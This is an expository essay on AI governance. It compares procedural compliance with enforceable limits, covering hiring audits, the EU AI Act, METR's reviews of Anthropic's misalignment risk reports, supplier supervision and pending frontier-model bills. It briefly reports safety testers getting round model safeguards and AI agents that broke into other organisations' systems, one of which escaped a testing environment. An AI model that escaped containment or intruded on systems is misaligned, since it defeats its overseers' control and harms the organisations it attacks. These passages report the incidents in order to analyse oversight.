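The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer users at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling. Regulators can check that the option exists without choosing what anyone sees, and each user, rather than the regulator or the platform, decides whether to switch it on. Users who keep the default still get the ranking the platform has chosen for them.

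## When do compliance procedures take the place of enforceable limits?

Procedures take the place of enforceable limits when a company can comply just by completing them and nobody outside the company can challenge the outcome. Many AI laws require companies to follow procedures rather than keep their systems within a limit. A company may have to assess risks, write technical documents, appoint a reviewer or hire an auditor. These steps can help it find and fix problems. They can also give its decisions procedural legitimacy, meaning that people accept a decision because the company followed the prescribed steps, whatever the result.

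### Formal structures, audits and courts

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt departments, job titles and written policies that do little for their daily work because the governments, funders and public they depend on expect to see them. If these structures would get in the way of the work, an organisation keeps the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school, for instance, may keep careful records of its teachers' qualifications while hardly anyone inspects their lessons. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders assume in good faith that a properly organised school teaches well, so they don't look closely at the teaching.

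In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power explained why auditors may not look closely either. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, because there is too much of it or experts disagree about what good work is, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it. An auditor might confirm that a hospital reviews surgical errors and keeps minutes of the meetings, without assessing any operations. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people while revealing little. He also worried about the opposite of decoupling, in which staff take audits so seriously that they neglect whatever the auditors don't measure.

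The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but barely specified what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaints procedures. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that judges gradually came to accept these as signs of compliance, so employers had helped to shape the law that applied to them. For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over that period to infer fair treatment from the existence of such structures without asking whether they worked.

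Since 1998, American employers have been able to defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use their complaints procedure. If employees stay silent because earlier complainants lost their jobs, a judge who looks only at the written procedure will not learn why. Judges do sometimes examine how a procedure works in practice, as in the Cigna case, where patients could cite an average review time of 1.2 seconds.

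### Could more regulation weaken control?

On these theories, formal structures may fail to improve control. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) makes the stronger claim that adding structures to govern AI can reduce an organisation's control. Frimpong separates governance formalisation, such as committees, policies and reporting systems, from governance control, the actual ability to direct, change or stop a system, and proposes four mechanisms by which regulation can increase formalisation while reducing control.

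Authority fragments when an organisation spreads decisions about AI across its legal, compliance, data and technology departments. In a bank that uses AI for lending, each department may have a say, but none can order a change. Governance becomes symbolic when an organisation sets up visible bodies without power, such as an ethics committee that can't veto a launch. Control moves outside an organisation that relies on vendors for its AI and for the tools it uses to show compliance. In the remaining mechanism, which Frimpong calls authority paralysis, approvals take so long and officials worry so much about liability that nobody acts in time.

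Suppose the invented welfare agency responds to new rules by requiring four departments to approve any change to its fraud software, one after another, and each takes a week. The bad update added 500 flags a week, so the agency would stop 2,000 more payments than usual while it waited for approval. An official with the power to suspend the software could prevent nearly all of these extra stoppages. The approval process causes this harm only because the agency applies it to emergencies as well as ordinary changes.

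Nobody has tested the hypothesis. Frimpong built it from existing theory, calls the propositions exploratory and doesn't expect the effect in every organisation. The effect should be strongest where systems are complex, vendors supply them and the people overseeing AI have little power. Those conditions also make the hypothesis hard to prove. A large bank with complicated software may attract more regulation and have less control than a small firm, even if the regulation doesn't reduce its control.

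The claim about vendors is the least convincing part, because organisations without engineers would buy AI even if nobody regulated it. In British finance, regulation seems to have helped firms get better terms from their suppliers. A fair test would follow similar organisations before and after a rule that covered only some of them, and measure how long each took to stop a faulty system in an unannounced drill.

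### How companies fill in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. Lawmakers expected European standards bodies to supply the detail in harmonised standards, technical documents that turn general requirements into testable ones. Authorities presume that a provider that follows such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

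The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, so the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act. The postponement has since become law, delaying the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as welfare and hiring, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

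Even then, most providers of systems for these uses will assess their own conformity. Only some biometric systems require an independent body to take part. Just Security argues that providers will therefore set the standards for their own products. A provider has to decide what counts as accurate enough and records its decision in its technical documents. If a dispute reaches court before a standard is published, those documents may be the most detailed account of what the requirement means, and judges are likely to refer to them.

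With the looser of the two thresholds discussed earlier, the fraud-scoring software classified 94.9% of claims correctly, but only 14% of its flags were correct. A vendor could define accuracy as the share of all claims classified correctly, set itself a target of 90% and pass. An inspector who compared the software with the vendor's documents would find nothing wrong. If a public standard required at least half of all flags to be correct, the software would fail with either threshold.

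The argument about courts is still a prediction, because no court can apply these requirements to a welfare system before December 2027, and the standards may be ready by then. Even once published, the standards may be weak. Just Security notes that companies help draft them and have reasons to keep the wording loose.

Just Security also suggests that the Dutch tax authority lacked an external benchmark that could have forced a correction before so many families suffered. A published limit on errors might have exposed the faulty risk model, but it wouldn't have changed the harsh repayment rule.

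### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates or consider staff for promotion have had to get an independent audit each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Federal guidelines written in 1978 with paper tests in mind generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires the calculation but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with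 the law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). Employers without published audit reports didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit.

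An outsider can't see how much weight an employer gives a score. A missing report may mean that the employer doesn't use AI, has decided the law doesn't apply, or has an audit it doesn't want to publish. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit could provide the evidence for it. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the impact ratios they collected were above 0.8.

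Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The other results are hard to trust because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

Suppose another 50 people had applied in the example without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them, 40 of 150 women would have advanced, or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the women's rate would rise to 60%, higher than the men's. In a similar calculation for the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the most pessimistic assumption, or 28% if the applicants with missing demographic data had the same mix of groups as the others.

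The city's rules also let auditors largely decide how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An auditor may combine data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. One auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator. Such an audit could report every required item without showing how real candidates fared.

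### What the comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

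The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The violations were only potential, but the difference suggests that the law was easier to enforce than the department's record implied. Anyone can check whether a published audit contains what the city's rules require.

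The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers at Nelson Mullins, still listed the enforcement gaps among three developments that employers should note in August 2026.

The interviews could help most, because officials could ask how much weight an employer gives a score. None of these promises would add a minimum impact ratio to the law, so even perfect enforcement would not let the department stop an employer from using a biased tool. Stopping the employer would still require a case under another law.

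### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI companies also publish their own risk assessments and invite outsiders to check them. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 186-page report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models are those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers.

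In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

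The reasons behind a safety conclusion determine how long it holds. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor needs a new argument. A company that looks only at whether METR agreed with it would miss this.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some points of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

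METR had much more access for its next two publications, in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from AI that automates AI research. But it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how its threshold for automated research has changed since the previous edition. A company that writes and revises its own threshold, and judges whether its models have crossed it, can make an honest mistake at each step and has a commercial interest in the answer.

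The extra access also came with a restriction on what the public could learn. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers, which is a plausible reason. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

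METR's criticism has had some effect. In May it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Anthropic has to think through its argument to repair it, and might discover a real danger in the process. But METR can't make the company delay a model, even if the argument for the model's safety is weak.

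### Can AI auditors be as independent as accountants?

Langenbucher argues in *AI Gatekeepers* that AI has no equivalent of the independent financial auditor. Accountants compare a company's books with established rules, while AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. An accountancy firm with thousands of clients also risks its reputation with all of them if it approves false accounts. A new AI auditor has little reputation to lose, and if one client provides a third of its income, it may lose more from a harsh report than from a lenient one.

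METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but companies it assesses give it access to their models and free use of them. In a highly critical blog post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its access.

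METR's published criticisms count against the suggestion that it only tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. Gyges's argument about power is stronger. An auditor that a company can dismiss at any time has no way to make the company hand over evidence it requests. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, who could have the same weakness.

Accountants became independent through legislation as well as high professional standards. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more from other work for it. After Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Legislators could do something similar for AI.

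Langenbucher recommends accreditation and independence rules for AI auditors, disclosure of testing methods, and a body inside each client similar to an audit committee. But Langenbucher opposes making them strictly liable for mistakes at this stage. While standards are so unsettled, auditors would probably protect themselves with excessive checks rather than better ones.

### When procedures work

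Cary Coglianese and David Lazer gave a more favourable account of procedure in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a filter on a chimney, or limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Management-based regulation instead requires each company to study its own risks, plan how to reduce them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this can work better when companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure results. Both conditions are common in AI. A company also knows its own operations better than an inspector does, and may find cheap improvements once it has to look for them.

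American rules on toxic chemicals provide some of the best evidence on whether required procedures change what companies do. In the 1990s, 14 states had programmes that made factories plan how to prevent pollution. Massachusetts, for example, did not require factories to carry out their plans. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 factories, Lori Bennear found that those under planning rules cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than similar factories elsewhere. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because factories had used up the easy improvements.

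The factories reported these releases themselves, so some of the reduction could be a change in reporting. But they reported to a public federal register that set out what to count, so neighbours, journalists and officials could compare a factory's figures from year to year, whatever its plan said. A welfare agency's risk assessment would be more useful if the agency also had to publish how many of its flags turned out to be wrong, using a method set by someone else.

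From the late 1990s, US rules combined safety planning by meat companies with a limit on salmonella. Companies had to identify and monitor the points at which contamination could occur, while government inspectors tested for the bacteria. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that made minced beef, failed three rounds of tests. The Department of Agriculture tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department couldn't withdraw them on the basis of these tests, because the salmonella might have been in the meat when the company bought it. Officials could still test for salmonella, but they had lost their strongest response to a failed test.

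### How to tell a limit from a formality

Two questions help distinguish an enforceable limit from a procedure that only looks like one: whether an outsider can find the firm non-compliant by a standard it did not write, and whether that finding has consequences. Just Security proposes a version of the first question, which is whether a regulator can judge a provider by something other than the provider's own choices.

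| Requirement | Can an outsider find non-compliance? | Does anything follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a hiring audit in New York | Yes, if the law clearly covers the tool | Fines are possible, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025 |
| Impact ratio in that audit | No, because the law sets no minimum | Nothing under this law |
| Accuracy under the AI Act | Only with difficulty until standards exist | Correction, recall or fines, once the rules apply |
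| Anthropic's risk threshold | METR can disagree, but Anthropic wrote the threshold | Nothing that METR can order |
| Salmonella limit for minced beef | Yes, by testing the meat | Not closure for failing the tests alone, after 2001 |

A company does not always control a standard it proposes. TikTok proposed a commitment to update its advertising archive within 24 hours, but could no longer change it alone once the European Commission made it binding. Anthropic, by contrast, can revise its own risk thresholds between reports.

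The two questions don't show whether a limit is worth having. A rule that every letter to a claimant must use 12-point type would pass, since anyone could measure the type and a regulator could fine the agency for breaking it. The agency could obey this rule and still stop payments to thousands of honest people.

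## What would let public bodies constrain AI systems while they run?

The invented welfare agency had a contract with its vendor, and its managers could tell staff to disregard the flags, but it still failed the four-part test because it couldn't see, change and stop the software in time. Legislators, regulators and scholars have proposed several ways to give public bodies that control. A few are already law, but most of the plans for the most advanced models are still drafts or promises.

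### Supervising suppliers directly

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks and left the banks to manage their own suppliers. This works badly when many banks share a supplier. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes an October 2025 outage in which a fault in cloud infrastructure affected many financial firms at once. Britain and the EU now supervise the most important suppliers directly, so their powers don't depend on what each bank negotiated in its contract.

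In Britain the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators usually recommend the company, but the Treasury can act without a recommendation, according to the *Critical third parties* page of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA, the Bank of England and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, then jointly oversee the company's critical services. Their rules for these companies cover scenario tests, self-assessments, incident reports and crisis rehearsals (Bank of England, 2024).

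Under *312N Power of direction*, a section of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulators can also order a critical third party to do, or stop doing, "anything specified in the direction", and can set the method and the deadline. The direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers this necessary. The company receives written reasons, can argue its case and can go to a tribunal, but the direction can already be in force while it does so. Ofcom, by contrast, must hear a platform's response before making a final decision. A company that follows a direction meant to protect financial stability is also generally immune from claims for damages, so it can't cite the threat of a customer's lawsuit as a reason to delay.

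If a supplier designated by the Treasury breaks the rules, regulators can ban it from serving financial firms or limit how it does so. But *312R Disciplinary measures* allows this only if the regulator is satisfied that it won't threaten the stability of the financial system. The Treasury designates suppliers because losing their services could threaten that stability, so regulators will rarely be able to ban one outright. They could more easily bar it from taking new customers or attach conditions to a single service.

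The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with Oracle's British subsidiary. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five suppliers of financial data, software and payment services on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. MPs on the Treasury Committee had demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, so it has done about half of what they asked.

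Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that an AI supplier could qualify for Treasury designation if a failure or disruption of its service posed a risk to financial stability. This test suits a model that goes offline during trading hours much better than a lending model that runs perfectly but wrongly rejects thousands of creditworthy people. The power of direction is broader, because a regulator can use it to advance any of its statutory objectives, but the regulator can direct only companies the Treasury has already designated.

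The designated companies have publicly welcomed the regime. Google was slightly more guarded than the others, saying in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* that the regime would work "with effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". These statements are weak evidence of support, since few companies would openly criticise a new supervisor at the start. The regulators have not yet settled how to recover the cost of supervision and are asking for views until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

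### The EU's version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to identify the suppliers the sector depends on most, and designated 19 of them as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

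OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. On 2 December 2026, officials told a conference in Paris that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, but nobody gave a timetable. A company might want supervision because being supervised reassures banks, or because it expects the supervision to be light. Britain's rules restrict how a designated company may refer to its status, which should make it harder to present designation as an endorsement.

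The EU's overseers can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, but they can't give suppliers orders as broad as Britain's. Under Article 42 of DORA, a supplier has 60 days to tell its overseer that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of the service. The fines in Article 35 punish a supplier for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, rather than for rejecting a recommendation. They can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total, which is a twelfth of the maximum fine under the Digital Services Act.

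*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control European regulators will gain over American cloud providers, even where the list includes EU subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Dublin, for example, can answer regulators' letters and admit inspectors, but the engineers who change the software may work in Seattle.

Neither regime has run long enough to show whether it prevents harm. American bank regulators have had the power to examine banks' service providers since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, so direct supervision is at least workable. The case for extending it to AI is also stronger now. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, and that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies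 and providers. In July the FCA's Sheldon Mills went further and suggested that Britain review whether to regulate general-purpose models themselves, because they shape people's decisions about money (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*).

### Limits set in advance

Even an order that takes effect immediately can come too late. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and no regulator could have understood the fault, drafted an order and delivered it in that time. Many of the machines still had to be repaired by hand over the following days. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages.

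A regulator or a buyer can require in advance that vendors release updates in stages. Suppose the welfare vendor had first tried its new model on a random 5% of claims, or 500 of the 10,000 that arrive each week. The old version would have flagged about 20 of them and the new one about 45. The agency could have set a rule beforehand that the software returns to the old version if the new one flags more than 30 claims in the trial. Chance alone would trigger that rule in about one in a hundred trials of a harmless update, and the rule would miss an update this bad about as often. The trial would have stopped about 25 more payments than usual, compared with the 1,500 that the agency stopped before its managers noticed.

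A staged release, like any testing before installation, delays repairs. If the vendor is fixing a version that wrongly stops 500 payments a week, a one-week trial on 5% of claims means that about 475 payments are still wrongly stopped that week. On these figures, a staged release prevents 1,475 wrongful stops when the update is bad and allows 475 more when the update is an urgent repair, so it is worth having unless urgent repairs outnumber bad updates by more than about three to one. An exemption for emergencies would improve the balance, provided that someone other than the vendor decides what counts as an emergency.

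Stock markets already use limits of this kind on trading that is largely automated. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. They don't have to work out which program is selling or why. But a badly chosen limit can do harm. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped.

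Britain's power of direction seems broad enough for a regulator to require a designated supplier to release updates in stages. In welfare, an agency could include the same requirement in its contract, or a legislature could make it law.

### Engineers on the public payroll

Somebody in government has to set the limit of 30 flags and notice when the software reaches it. Public technical capacity means staff who can test a system, question a vendor's explanation and, if necessary, run an alternative.

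This may take fairly few people. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If testing each high-impact system took one specialist four weeks a year, the work would require about 40 full-time staff. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, they would cost about $10 million a year, roughly a fifth of what Michigan paid for MiDAS. The four weeks and the $250,000 are assumptions, and a medical system might take ten times as long to test as a document sorter. Even several times this cost would be small compared with the cost of the systems themselves.

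Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its researchers found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. It also says that the time its experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Companies give the institute access voluntarily, and it has no power to order changes. It has technical expertise without legal authority, the reverse of many regulators. The European Commission has tried to combine the two by setting up its own technical centre in Seville to support its investigations of platforms.

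Public teams can also disappear quickly. The US General Services Administration had an in-house group of technologists, 18F, that helped agencies build and buy software until the administration closed it in March 2025. Caputo (2026) observes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the US government is cutting its expert staff while telling agencies to adopt AI faster.

A government can go further and build the system itself. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released a language model, Apertus, along with its weights, training data and code. The welfare agency could use a model like this to read payslips, and could examine the data it was trained on. But the model would be less capable than the best commercial ones.

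Public ownership comes closest to meeting all four parts of the test, but it didn't prevent Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal. It also removes a supplier that might refuse to take part in mass surveillance. The case for building public systems is therefore much stronger when an outside body, such as an audit office, can see the logs and publish what it finds.

### Using AI to scrutinise government

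Caputo proposes that courts, legislatures and the public use AI to understand government decisions, including those that agencies make with AI. The argument starts from what Caputo calls the "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to deal with complicated technologies, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the experts are right. American courts have therefore tended to check whether an agency kept a record, gave reasons and followed the correct procedure. Those procedures have accumulated. Changing a single number in one air pollution standard recently took three years, and officials had to process 700,000 comments.

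AI could make such decisions easier to understand. A judge's staff might ask a model to find every assumption on which a pollution estimate depends, where today they have time only to confirm that the agency wrote one down. Caputo proposes changes to administrative law to make this possible when agencies themselves use AI. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would require them to follow a fresh legal process for any update that in effect amends the rule the system applies. Under "deference to audit", courts would trust an agency because it had tested its AI against set standards, rather than because it claimed expertise.

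The trigger addresses the welfare agency's problem most directly, but its usefulness depends on which changes count as material. It would have to count changed decisions. Comparing the total number of flags from the old and new versions would catch a rise from 400 to 900, but it would miss a new version that also produced 400 flags, with only 100 on the same claims as before. Three hundred people would lose their flag and 300 others would gain one, so 600 decisions would change.

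A public comment requirement would also need an exception for urgent repairs, because a comment period can take months and claimants would keep losing money while they waited for the fix. The exception would have to be narrow, or vendors and agencies would call every update urgent.

One danger of deferring to audits is that judges could come to accept an audit as evidence of fair software, as they came to accept complaints procedures as evidence of fair employment. Caputo would make deference depend on standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, but this helps only if someone other than the agency and its vendor sets the standards. Judges might also rely on a model from the same company that supplied the agency, and that model could miss the same errors.

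This is a legal argument, and nobody has tested the complete scheme. Caputo says the basic version would work with current technology but would need testing in each field. A good trial would plant errors in an agency record, give the record to two groups of lawyers, and let only one group use AI. The result would show whether AI makes a decision easier to check or only easier to summarise.

### Regulators for hire

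Governments could also focus less on how a system works and more on its results, leaving much of the inspection to private firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which write the detailed rules, monitor their clients and compete to find better or cheaper methods. Officials check the results and can withdraw a licence.

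In the welfare example, a legislature might require at least half of all fraud flags to be correct. One licensed regulatory firm could monitor the vendor's logs continuously, and another could run surprise tests every month. Either could have the power to suspend the software. Hadfield and Clark argue that such firms could pay for scarce technical talent and adapt faster than a government department.

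The main objection is that companies would capture the private regulators they pay. Credit rating agencies are a worrying precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011), 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

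Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge private regulators by outcomes and remove the lenient ones. This works for outcomes that officials can count soon enough, such as wrongful fraud flags, but poorly for a rare catastrophe, because a careless regulator and a careful one may have identical records until it happens. Governments would also struggle to remove a private regulator that supervised most of the industry.

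English legal services already have two layers of this kind, although firms can't choose between regulators in the way Hadfield and Clark propose. The Solicitors Regulation Authority supervises law firms, and the Legal Services Board supervises the authority. A review for the board found that the authority had not acted effectively in the case of the law firm Axiom Ince, but the review came after the firm had collapsed in 2023 with more than £60 million of clients' money missing.

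Private regulators' incentives also depend on how governments pay them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies regulatory markets using a mathematical model in which companies and regulators learn from one another's behaviour. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe conduct, because AI companies would adjust to the level of scrutiny and regulators would lose their reason to improve it. It recommends paying regulators unless officials find that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. Governments would still need people who can recognise what regulators missed, so regulatory markets reduce the need for public engineers without removing it.

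### Powers over the most advanced models

Rules for frontier models, the most capable ones, range from binding law to informal promises.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enacted and binding | Officials can demand information, evaluate a model and order its restriction or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted and binding | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
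| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies form safety teams and hire auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | A regulator could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside companies |
| Amodei's plan | An outline for legislation | Government could block risky training |

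The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Two months later it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. One of the agents had escaped from a testing environment, and the Act, which regulates products on the market, may not cover a model that its developer is still testing.

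California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't authorize the state to halt a model. It normally gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, probably without knowing exactly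 what the auditors must check.

The accord could still be useful, because a company's safety team may be able to stop a model within minutes, which no government department can do from outside. But the team works for the company, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces embarrassment or political pressure rather than a legal penalty.

Three proposals in Congress would create binding powers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials could block a model, but developers would know less beforehand about what was acceptable. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR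 Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to supervising a model in use because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

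Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes strong legislation more likely, as Transformer argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). President Trump would still have to sign it, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

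### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

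Evaluators inside a laboratory would solve part of the problem that METR had with Anthropic's risk reports. They could see evidence as it appeared, and if the law protected their access, the company couldn't revoke that access after a critical finding. The waiting period would give them time to test a model before engineers relied on it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that an established company wants rules that suit it and hold back its competitors, which is different from the worry about private regulators. Anthropic can afford to house evaluators and wait 90 days, while a smaller rival trying to catch up might lose its investors. Anthropic also markets itself as careful, so rules that reward care could help its business.

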